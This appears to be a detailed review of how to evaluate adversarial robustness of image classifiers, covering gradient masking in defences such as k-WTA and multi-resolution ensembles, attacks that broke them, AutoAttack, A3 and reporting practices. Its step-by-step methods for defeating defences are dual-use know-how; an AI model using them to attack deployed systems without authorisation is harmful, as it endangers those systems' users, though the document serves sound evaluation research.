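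They varied one camera parameter at a time. For a sideways turn of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25% of MNIST digits and 7% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, they certified none for any of the six camera movements. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of pictures for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

Durand and colleagues interpret these rates as evidence that the networks are highly vulnerable, but failing to certify a picture does not show that the network misclassifies it. The enclosing region grows looser as the movement gets larger, and 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for turns of up to 1 degree to zero for turns of up to 10 degrees, and the looser bounds may explain some of that fall. A grid over the single camera angle would have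 shown how many of the uncertified pictures fail.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, allow several objects to move separately. They split the picture into layers, such as the two arms of a simulated double pendulum, and give each layer a mask that marks its pixels. They calculate bounds for each layer and its mask, then combine them with the formula that graphics software uses to place one layer over another. Interpolation also blends the mask edges, so a pixel changes gradually when one layer slides over another. The bounds can therefore cover overlapping objects.

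They used these bounds to enclose every state that a simulated system could reach when a neural network controls it from pictures. The method works for flat layers that shift and turn, but not when a new side of a solid object comes into view. None of these certification methods has covered a space like the seven-parameter traffic-sign scenes, so the accuracies measured there remain upper limits on the worst-case accuracy, with no certified lower limit.

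## Defences that looked robust because gradient attacks failed

A classifier's own loss can be flat or jagged, so PGD can fail even when the attacker changes pixels directly rather than through an image generator. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that harmful inputs exist but the model's gradients do not point towards them.

The problem was common by 2018. At that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, seven of nine new defences without formal proofs relied on gradient masking. New attacks soon broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Some of these defences rounded the input, which left no useful gradient, so attackers replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Other defences added randomness, which changed the gradient from one run to the next, so attackers averaged it over many runs, a technique called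 expectation over transformation (EoT).

### Gradients lost to rounding

Gradient masking can arise by accident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model's probability for the correct label approaches 1. If the correct label's score is 120 above every other score, the other labels have probabilities of about 10⁻⁵² or less. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds these to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move. Dividing all the scores by 100 cuts the lead to 1.2 and restores a usable gradient without changing the predicted label.

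Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network that looked robust because a gradient attack failed. Its accuracy was 81.30% with no attack and 79.67% when Auto-PGD maximised cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 41.16% when Auto-PGD instead maximised a loss that divides one difference between class scores by another, which cancels out the overall scale of the scores.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks trained to read marks on ballots. The networks often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. A modified version of Croce and Hein's loss overcame the problem.

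### An activation that makes the loss jump

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients on purpose. They wanted harmful inputs to be "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning the inputs would still exist but gradient attacks would not find them.

Their defence replaces each ReLU with a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version with the best results, k was 10% of the layer's size.

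Suppose a layer produces the values 5.0, 3.001, 3.000 and 1.2, and k is 2, so only the two largest values get through. A unit in the next layer has weights of 1, 2, −1 and 1 for the four values, so its total is 5.0 + 6.002, or about 11.0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 3.002, that value replaces the second, and the total drops to 5.0 − 3.002, or about 2.0. With ReLUs, all four values would get through both times, and the total would change by only 0.002.

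A change of winners in one layer can cause further changes in later layers. A smaller k tends to make the jumps larger, because the values competing for the last place are then higher.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that, in a layer with random weights, almost any change to the input above a certain size alters the set of winners. That size shrinks as the layer gets wider, so the jumps get closer together. The theorem describes a network before training, so for trained networks they relied on plots, which showed a very rugged loss.

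The jumps did not prevent training, because training adds up the loss over many examples and a jump in one example's loss barely affects the total. An attacker can smooth out the jumps in a similar way by averaging the loss over many noisy copies of one picture.

Xiao and colleagues gave three reasons to expect real robustness. They knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA and argued that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer. The gradient attacks they tried left k-WTA networks more accurate than ReLU networks. They also ran a transfer attack, which creates adversarial images for one network and tries them on another. Transfer attacks had done better than gradient attacks on some earlier defences with masked gradients, but they did worse on k-WTA. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

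| Training | Activation | No attack | Strongest attack they tried | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Standard | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

The transfer test was weak evidence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness or less. The result also depends on how similar the network under attack is to the one used to make the pictures, and Xiao and colleagues made the pictures in the table using a network with a different architecture.

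### Averaging over 20,000 noisy pictures

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD on the k-WTA networks for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score as they changed an image by up to 0.1% in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again. Each gradient therefore described the slope only as far as the nearest jump, and the loss could jump many times within the attacker's budget of 8/255, or about 3% of the pixel range.

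Their final attack took 100 steps. At each step, it estimated the slope of the averaged loss from 20,000 noisy versions of the current picture, with a standard deviation of 8/255. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the network with standard training, and from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. (The published table gives the second claim as 50.7%.)

The ReLU network with the same training kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest attack that Xiao and colleagues tried, so k-WTA made adversarial training worse. A likely reason is that PGD could not find good training examples on the jagged loss. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences in their study. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

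They probably estimated the slope with finite differences, which compare the loss at separate points and so include the effect of the jumps. Their text describes this method, but their printed formula averages ordinary gradients, which would leave the jumps out. The formula also divides by the standard deviation of the noise, which suits finite differences but not an average of gradients, so it may contain a misprint. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for a security-testing library, includes an adapted version of the attack and also describes it as finite differences.

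The tutorial demonstrates the attack on five pictures. One implementation of PGD succeeded on none of them. A second, which keeps the best point of each run instead of the last, succeeded on two. With averaging over 300 samples per step, PGD succeeded on four. Five pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, but the second result is consistent with a loss that jumps at almost every step, since the last point of a run may then be much worse for the attacker than an earlier one.

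### A search that uses no gradients

Croce and Hein reached a similar conclusion about k-WTA with a different method. They used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores, so missing or misleading gradients don't affect it. At each step, the search changes a square block of pixels at a random position while keeping the total change close to the limit of the budget. It keeps the new change if it improves the attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*).

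They tested the k-WTA network whose reported accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack. The table shows the results for each part of AutoAttack alone and for a longer run of Square Attack.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.28% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change | Yes | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Yes | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free loss aimed at nine wrong labels | Yes | 32.34% |
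| Square Attack, 5,000 evaluations | No | 20.44% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 evaluations, 10 restarts | No | 8.0% |

FAB found no adversarial examples. The last figure comes from 500 test pictures, so its margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

Gradient attacks can also succeed where Square Attack fails. On this network, they broke almost a tenth of the pictures that the standard run of Square Attack missed. On another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 71.43% under Square Attack and 0.53% under Auto-PGD. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model masks its gradients therefore needs both kinds of attack.

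### Smoothing with 16 samples

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, built a smoothing attack that needs much less computation. It is standard PGD, except that at each step it draws 16 noisy copies of the current picture, computes the ordinary gradient at each and follows the average.

They tested it on six defences. Four of these (PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA) add random noise inside the network, so the attack also averages over 16 random draws for each copy. The researchers retrained these four, so their accuracy may differ from the published figures. Anti-Adversaries adds a layer in front of the classifier that makes the loss discontinuous. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after 100 steps.

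| Defence | PGD | PGD with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| PNI | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| L2P | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 48.2% | 30.7% |

WCA was their own defence, published a year earlier.

Each smoothed step needs 16 times as many gradients as a plain step, so the columns do not compare equal amounts of computation. A fairer comparison for k-WTA is between 10 smoothed steps, which used 160 gradients and left 33.1% accuracy, and 100 plain steps, which used 100 gradients and left 48.2%. The extra 60 gradients probably do not explain the 15-point gap, because increasing the smoothed attack from 160 to 1,600 gradients lowered accuracy only slightly further.

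The attack by Eustratiadis and colleagues still left k-WTA with far more accuracy than the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached. It used 16 samples, compared with 20,000 in Tramèr's attack, and the two k-WTA networks may have been trained differently. It also averaged ordinary gradients, so it could use the slopes between jumps in the loss but not the jumps. Eustratiadis and colleagues prove that their estimate of the averaged loss becomes more accurate as the number of samples grows. But the proof assumes a limit on how fast the network's output can change, which k-WTA violates, and it covers only the value of the loss, not its slope.

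Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 worked best. Narrower noise did not smooth the loss enough, and wider noise sampled pictures too different from the current one. Avoiding gradients does not help if the attack searches only tiny distances. ZOO, which estimates slopes by changing one pixel at a time and comparing the losses, was a much weaker attack than PGD and left k-WTA with 70.2% accuracy, or 64.5% with smoothing.

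The problem was visible in plots of the loss, which was rugged for all six defences but looked smooth for nine of the top networks in the RobustBench ranking.

### Why attackers smooth pixels instead of using a grid

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a grid with only two settings for each value would have more than 10⁹²⁴ points. Smoothing only estimates a direction in which to climb, and the number of samples this needs grows much more slowly with the number of colour values than the grid does.

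Suppose the loss rises in a straight line, and the attacker estimates its direction from M pairs of opposite noisy points in n dimensions. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is then roughly

√( M / (M + n + 1) ).

With 3,072 dimensions and 10,000 pairs, the cosine is about 0.87, an angle of 29 degrees. With three parameters, about 13 pairs give the same accuracy. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the number of points in a grid grows exponentially. A jagged loss adds noise, so more pairs are needed in practice.

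Smoothing suits k-WTA because the noise is many times wider than the gap between jumps, so averaging removes the jumps and leaves the broad slope. For rotations, the peaks can be many degrees apart, and noise wide enough to merge them could also hide the highest one. An attacker with three parameters therefore gains more from a grid of starting points than from smoothing.

A failed grid search can support a guarantee of robustness if the loss has a known Lipschitz constant, but a failed smoothing attack can't, because it has explored only a tiny part of the search space.

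### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that combines many views of a picture:

1. Make copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, add random noise, shifts and colour changes, and give the network all the copies at once.
2. Read a prediction from several layers of the network, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier layers right.
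3. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across the layers. Each label's final score is its k-th highest result. In the released code k was 3.

The third step is meant to prevent one badly fooled layer from determining the output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the model produced pictures that people could recognise as the target label, which they took as support for their hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people.

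Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of input space through an image. The loss surface had very large spikes. When they fixed the defence's random choices, the surface became much smoother but still had a significant local optimum. Averaging the loss over many random draws also revealed a broad slope with small spikes.

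A second check confirmed that the original evaluation missed harmful inputs. After the model's last layer was retrained so that every picture had a harmful input within the budget, the same evaluation found one for only 60% of the pictures.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test pictures, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
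| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures were 10.9% and 13.6% when a picture counted as broken if either this attack or a similar one based on Auto-PGD succeeded. With 100 pictures, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 points, far less than the drop from AutoAttack's figures.

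Removing CrossMax strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, attacked that copy and tried the resulting images on the real defence. Unlike k-WTA, CrossMax is continuous, because the third-highest score changes without jumps. But the gradient of each label's score depends on only a few layers at a time, and which layers those are can change at any step. The transfer attack was strong because the copy differed from the target only in how it combined the scores, whereas the weak transfer attack on k-WTA had used a separate network.

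The recognisable pictures in the gradients were a poor guide to robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had gradients that made sense to people but was only modestly robust.

### A bug in the attack

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to how the attack limited changes to the image. The attack ran in rounds, and each round could change a pixel by up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after 20.

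Because the attack left the perturbation set, the accuracy it measured could be lower than the true worst-case accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and now save the finished images and check them with a separate program. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence, which combines predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet152. In a preliminary measurement, it scored more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked a different model, so both results could be right. Both are far below the 48% originally claimed, but no one has re-tested the model behind that claim or the one that scored 72% on CIFAR-10, because neither is public.

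Fort's other objection is about what counts as an error. At a lecture, the audience saw two attacked pictures and a short list of labels, and agreed with the model's "wrong" answers. If an attack really turns a picture of a house into one of a road, the model is not wrong to call it a road. But two pictures are weak evidence of how often this happens. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues published, only some of the changes were recognisable.

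### Cases from 2025 and 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, calls gradient masking a "still evolving" problem. In one of its examples, defences use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean a picture before classifying it. Some attack software computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion model, so the masking came from the evaluator's code. In another example, certain training settings made networks trained with TRADES look more robust than they were.

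Similar mistakes have appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that try to reconstruct a model's training pictures. New defences changed the gradients these attacks follow, but developers kept testing the defences with fixed attacks and settings, so some of the apparent privacy came from attacks that no longer worked properly.

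Some defences now also target gradient-free search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that distorts the model's output so that attacks relying on scores search in the wrong direction. The distortion is the same every time, so averaging doesn't remove it as it would random noise. In the paper's tests, the defence withstood two adaptive attacks, including one that uses averaging. It protects against attackers who see only the scores, but an attacker with the network's weights might be able to remove the distortion, much as Zhang and colleagues removed CrossMax.

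A failed attack does not always mean that the gradients are masked. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, seemed robust until its accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Models designed to reconstruct images more realistically lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. For one of these models, PGD with the true gradients was the strongest attack or close to it, and the loss was no spikier than that of a less realistic version, which suggests that the model's gradients were informative. At a budget of 16/255, though, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, so some masking may appear when the attacker can make larger changes.

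## How to test and report a robustness claim

An evaluator can use AutoAttack to test a model against pixel changes without choosing any settings. AutoAttack does not cover rotations, camera positions or patch locations, so anyone testing those has to design the search. Most of the same precautions apply to both kinds of test.

### Stating the ranges

A robustness claim should come with the range of every parameter and a description of the software that turns the parameters into an input. That description should include the pixel interpolation method, which can affect worst-case accuracy.

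It also helps to test more than one perturbation budget. Durgule trained two copies of a small network on adversarial versions of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, one with pixel changes of up to 0.1 and the other with changes of up to 0.2. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, the first copy's accuracy was 72.98% and the second's was 75.26%. With a budget of 0.2, the first fell to 8.35% and the second to 68.24%. Testing only at 0.1 would have made the two networks look about equally robust.

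Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found the same problem in rankings of published defences. They ran AutoAttack with ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 networks. When the budget limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking between budgets.

An attack that looks for the smallest harmful change tests many limits on the size of the change at once. If the smallest harmful rotation it finds for a picture is 12 degrees, that picture counts as broken for every limit of 12 degrees or more. Scionis and colleagues use such attacks for pixel changes.

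### Matching the cost

Different searches fail on different losses, so an evaluator should run several kinds of search and give each the same amount of computation, counting both forward and backward passes through the model.

The table shows one way to use about 1,200 passes per picture to test a rotation and two shifts. A 20-step PGD run takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes.

| Search | Settings | Passes |
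|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,200 random settings | 1,200 |
| Grid | 12 angles, 10 sideways and 10 vertical shifts | 1,200 |
| CMA-ES | 120 generations of 10 candidates | 1,200 |
| Random starts plus PGD | 29 starts, 20 steps each | 1,189 |
| Grid plus PGD | 27 starts, 20 steps each | 1,107 |

With many more parameters, the plain grid becomes too coarse to be useful, and CMA-ES or another global search has to replace it.

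Giving attacks the same number of passes through the model does not guarantee a fair comparison. In AttackBench, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful changes found by any attack, with 100% as a perfect match. For one type of pixel change on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but a version in a popular library scored about 26%. The library's version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller changes. On ImageNet, two other versions of Auto-PGD, which used different losses, scored 97% and 39%. A robustness claim should therefore state the code version, the loss, the step size and the numbers of steps and restarts, as well as the name of the attack.

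Such details are still often missing or inconsistent. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticizes robustness tests for mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven budgets.

### Keeping the worst result for each input

Suppose that attacks A and B each leave a model with 60% accuracy on 100 pictures. The evaluator records which pictures each attack broke:

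| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A succeeds | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model classifies only 45 pictures correctly under both attacks, so its worst-case accuracy on this set is at most 45%. The evaluator has to save the result for each picture to compute this bound, because the two scores of 60% do not determine it. The combined accuracy would be 60% if both attacks had broken the same 40 pictures, and 20% if they had broken entirely different ones.

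Carlini and colleagues recommend this calculation, which takes the worst result for each input and then averages over inputs. A less demanding method averages each attack's results over inputs and then reports the strongest attack, which gives 60% in the example. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) compared 576 attacks with a hypothetical best attack, built from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. They found that the best attack depended heavily on the data, the type of change allowed and how the model was trained, which is another reason to combine several attacks.

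For pixel attacks, the gain from combining is usually much smaller than 15 points. In Croce and Hein's main results, which cover 46 networks without random components, a network's accuracy under AutoAttack's combined attacks was never more than 2.2 points below its accuracy under the best single attack. A large gain suggests that the attacks are failing for different reasons and a third kind of search might find more errors.

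Testing a model that makes random choices takes more care. If such a model misclassifies an unaltered picture 5% of the time, 100 trials have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one error without any attack. Croce and Hein therefore ran randomised models five times and, for each picture, used the attack that did best on average.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

An evaluator can record accuracy after 100 evaluations per input, then 200, 400 and so on, keeping the worst result so far for each input. Measured accuracy can then only fall or stay level. If it is still falling at the last doubling, the search was too short, and the final figure mainly reflects when the evaluator stopped.

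A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduces A3, a program that searches for a good attack on each model. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy, and A3 left 63.56% with a limit of at most three seconds per picture for each attack. An evaluator might have stopped there, because the two results differed by less than 1.4 points. With a limit of 30 seconds, A3 reduced accuracy to 17.70%.

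The curve should therefore include several kinds of search, and at least one of them should keep running long after the curve seems to level off. If that takes too much compute on the full test set, a long run on 100 inputs is much better than none.

### Using the same judge for every model

A comparison of defences should use the strongest combination of attacks that the evaluator can feasibly run on all of them. Weaker attacks can hide large differences between defences, as they did for the traffic-sign networks. The evaluator can also try the harmful parameter settings found for one model on every other model, which takes one evaluation per setting for each model.

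To save computation, Scionis and colleagues built three sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per picture, each set extending the one before. They suggest rejecting a new model if it does worse under the smallest set than an established model does under the largest, because more passes can only lower the new model's accuracy.

That shows how the two models would rank under the 12,000-pass test, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust. The established model's accuracy is also an upper limit, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new model's.

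### Error bars

For an accuracy a measured on n inputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √( a(1 − a) / n ).

At 60% accuracy, this is 9.6 percentage points with 100 inputs, 3.0 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000.

This formula overstates the uncertainty when two attacks run on the same inputs, because only the inputs on which they disagree matter. Suppose attack A leaves 60% accuracy on 1,000 pictures and attack B leaves 58%. If B broke every picture A broke and 20 more, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If B broke 110 pictures that A missed, but missed 90 that A broke, the difference could easily be due to chance.

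Attacks with random starts also vary between runs. Yao and colleagues measured a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three runs of A3. Networks trained in the same way can vary much more, so a claim about a training method should be based on results from several networks.

These margins don't account for harmful inputs that every attack missed. In the 45% example, the margin describes how the result might change with a different sample of pictures. An evaluator should therefore write "at most 45%, with a margin of 10 points for the choice of pictures", because a plain "45% ± 10" suggests that the true worst case is equally likely to lie on either side.

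### Signs that PGD is failing

Several results should make an evaluator distrust a PGD attack:

- **A search without gradients finds errors that PGD missed.** Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per input and checking that they succeed less often than attacks with full access to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, gives similar advice. The cause need not be a deliberate defence. On eight of nine MNIST networks tested by Croce and Hein, the random search Square Attack beat both versions of Auto-PGD, and on the ninth it tied with the better one.
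- **More restarts keep lowering accuracy.** This happened on the Madry group's public MNIST network, where 50 restarts broke many digits that a single run had missed.
- **A very large budget does not bring accuracy to zero.** *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) includes this among its basic checks. With no limit on pixel changes, the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.
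- **The loss is jagged.** A plot of the loss around an input can reveal this, as it did for k-WTA.
- **Many steps do worse than one.** *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises the tests of a defence called Sabre, in which 100 steps of PGD left higher accuracy than a single step of FGSM.

The check with a large budget does not directly apply to rotations or camera positions. A ball may look like a ball at every angle, so a model can classify it correctly over the full 360 degrees even when the attack works properly. An evaluator can instead build a known error into a model and check that the search finds it.

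A smooth attack path is weak evidence for or against robustness. Durgule recorded the path that PGD took on 3,000 clothing pictures for each network, with a budget of 0.1. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the last step, 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at that budget were also only about 2 points apart, so we would expect similar loss curves. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness, but bases this on a comparison with accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, which were measured at a budget of 0.2.

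The results on gradient direction are more informative. Durgule measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 for the one trained with the larger budget, which was slightly more robust even at 0.1. So an unsteady gradient doesn't necessarily mean that a network is weak. The study used one small architecture and one dataset, and it did not check PGD's results with another kind of attack.

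### Automatic indicators of failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six warning signs into checks that software can run:

| Indicator | When it gives a warning |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by an average of 10% or more at 100 points very close to the input |
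| Silent success | The attack passed through a harmful input but returned a harmless one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in model but not the real one |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

Silent success was common. At the time, the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of a run, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This affected 23% of the images tested on a k-WTA network. Pintor and colleagues fixed that fault, averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy points and allowed more steps, which lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%. Two of the indicators still gave warnings, so the true worst-case accuracy may be below 9%.

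The indicators caught the faults in all seven flawed evaluations in the main experiment. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of those defences because earlier work had already exposed errors in the original tests, which makes the result less impressive. The experiment used 100 images per model, and three of the six indicators used only ten.

The indicators gave no warning for either of the two control models, whose evaluations were sound. One control had no defence, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, so there was no attack failure to detect. Only the other, with 48% accuracy under attack, could show whether the indicators give false alarms on a robust model.

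Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six more published defences and called all six evaluations unreliable. Each had triggered the "unconstrained failure" warning. Later results support that verdict for one defence and cast doubt on it for another. On a defence by Stutz and colleagues, which can reject suspicious inputs, the unconstrained attack failed on all ten pictures. A3 later reduced its accuracy to 26.87%, compared with 77.64% under AutoAttack. On a network by Carmon and colleagues, the unconstrained attack failed on three or four pictures out of ten, but A3 lowered accuracy only from 59.53% to 59.51%. A3's attacks on that network were all variants of Auto-PGD, so they may all miss the same adversarial examples. Still, the warning there probably reflected behaviour far outside the budget.

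A warning is therefore a reason to investigate, but testing should not stop just because no warning appears. Pintor and colleagues compare their method with software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

### What AutoAttack standardised

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
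2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest harmful change, again with nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 evaluations.

The scale-free loss in the second attack is a version of the "difference of logits ratio". In its simplest form, it is

−(z_correct − z_wrong) / (z₁ − z₃),

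where z_correct is the model's score for the correct label, z_wrong is the highest score of any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 120 and the next two score 60 and 20, the loss is −60/100 = −0.6. Dividing every score by 100 leaves it at −0.6 . The formula needs at least three labels, so a model with only two requires another loss.

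Before AutoAttack, developers chose their own attack settings and could easily choose weak ones. Croce and Hein fixed the settings in advance and found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 networks. For the remaining network, they found accuracy 0.03 points higher than reported, but its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation.

The mixture of attacks matters because each one sometimes fails badly. Compared with the best attack on the same network, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy up to 89 points higher, Square Attack up to 70 points, FAB up to 59 points, and the second attack in the list always less than 12 points.

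Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test", and later work supports that description. Its attacks do not adapt to the model. Yao and colleagues had to add substitute gradients before it could attack models with non-differentiable parts. Pintor and colleagues found that when it failed, it returned the original image, discarding near misses that might have fooled a slightly different model.

### Attack benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

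AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for its varied attacks and convergence checks. But *Auto-ART*, a review from April 2026, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

Scionis and colleagues ran the most direct recent check. They chose a set of attacks by how much each extra pass helped on 17 networks, then compared it with AutoAttack on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each. When the change to each pixel was limited, their 12,000-pass set matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 networks and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. When the overall size of the change was limited, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 and left accuracy 1.5 points lower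 on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under their set.

So AutoAttack works well for the kind of change researchers test most, and less well for others. It also used fewer passes, at most about 7,000 per picture on average, because it skips the remaining attacks once one breaks a picture.

Both AttackBench and the newer benchmark contain only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unreliable for models with masked gradients, and say that others could add gradient-free attacks and patches. For now, neither benchmark would reveal PGD's failures on rotations or camera positions.

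### Can adaptive testing be automated?

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that designing one "cannot be automated". They found stronger attacks on all 13 defences they studied, but no single strategy would have worked on every one. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested with attacks that their developers considered adaptive, but many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own.

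Yao and colleagues took up the challenge a year later with A3, which first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing parts that have no useful gradient. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, tests those on more pictures, and repeats until one is left. It adds that attack to its list and repeats the search on the pictures that attack failed on. An altered picture counts as a success only if it fools the original model.

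On ten of 24 defences, A3 found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more errors than AutoAttack. The gains were largest on unusual defences. On five networks from RobustBench with ordinary adversarial training, the two tools' results differed by at most 0.1 points. Some of the gains required a lot of computing time, including a 38-hour run on the k-WTA network.

Comparisons with attacks designed by experts gave mixed results. On the defence by Stutz and colleagues, A3 reduced accuracy to 26.87%, while the best hand-built attack reduced it to 31.6%. On another defence, A3 reduced accuracy to 3.07% and the experts reduced it to 0%. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network, the experts reduced accuracy to 0.16%. When Yao and colleagues removed the experts' method from A3's options, A3 still found a different attack that reduced accuracy to 2.31%.

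The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tramèr and colleagues say that the tools needed to break the 13 defences already existed, and that developers had combined them badly. A program can try combinations of known tools. Yao and colleagues accept that A3 automates only part of the process and cannot invent a new kind of attack. They considered such invention out of reach for automated methods in 2021, before AI agents could write and debug attack code.

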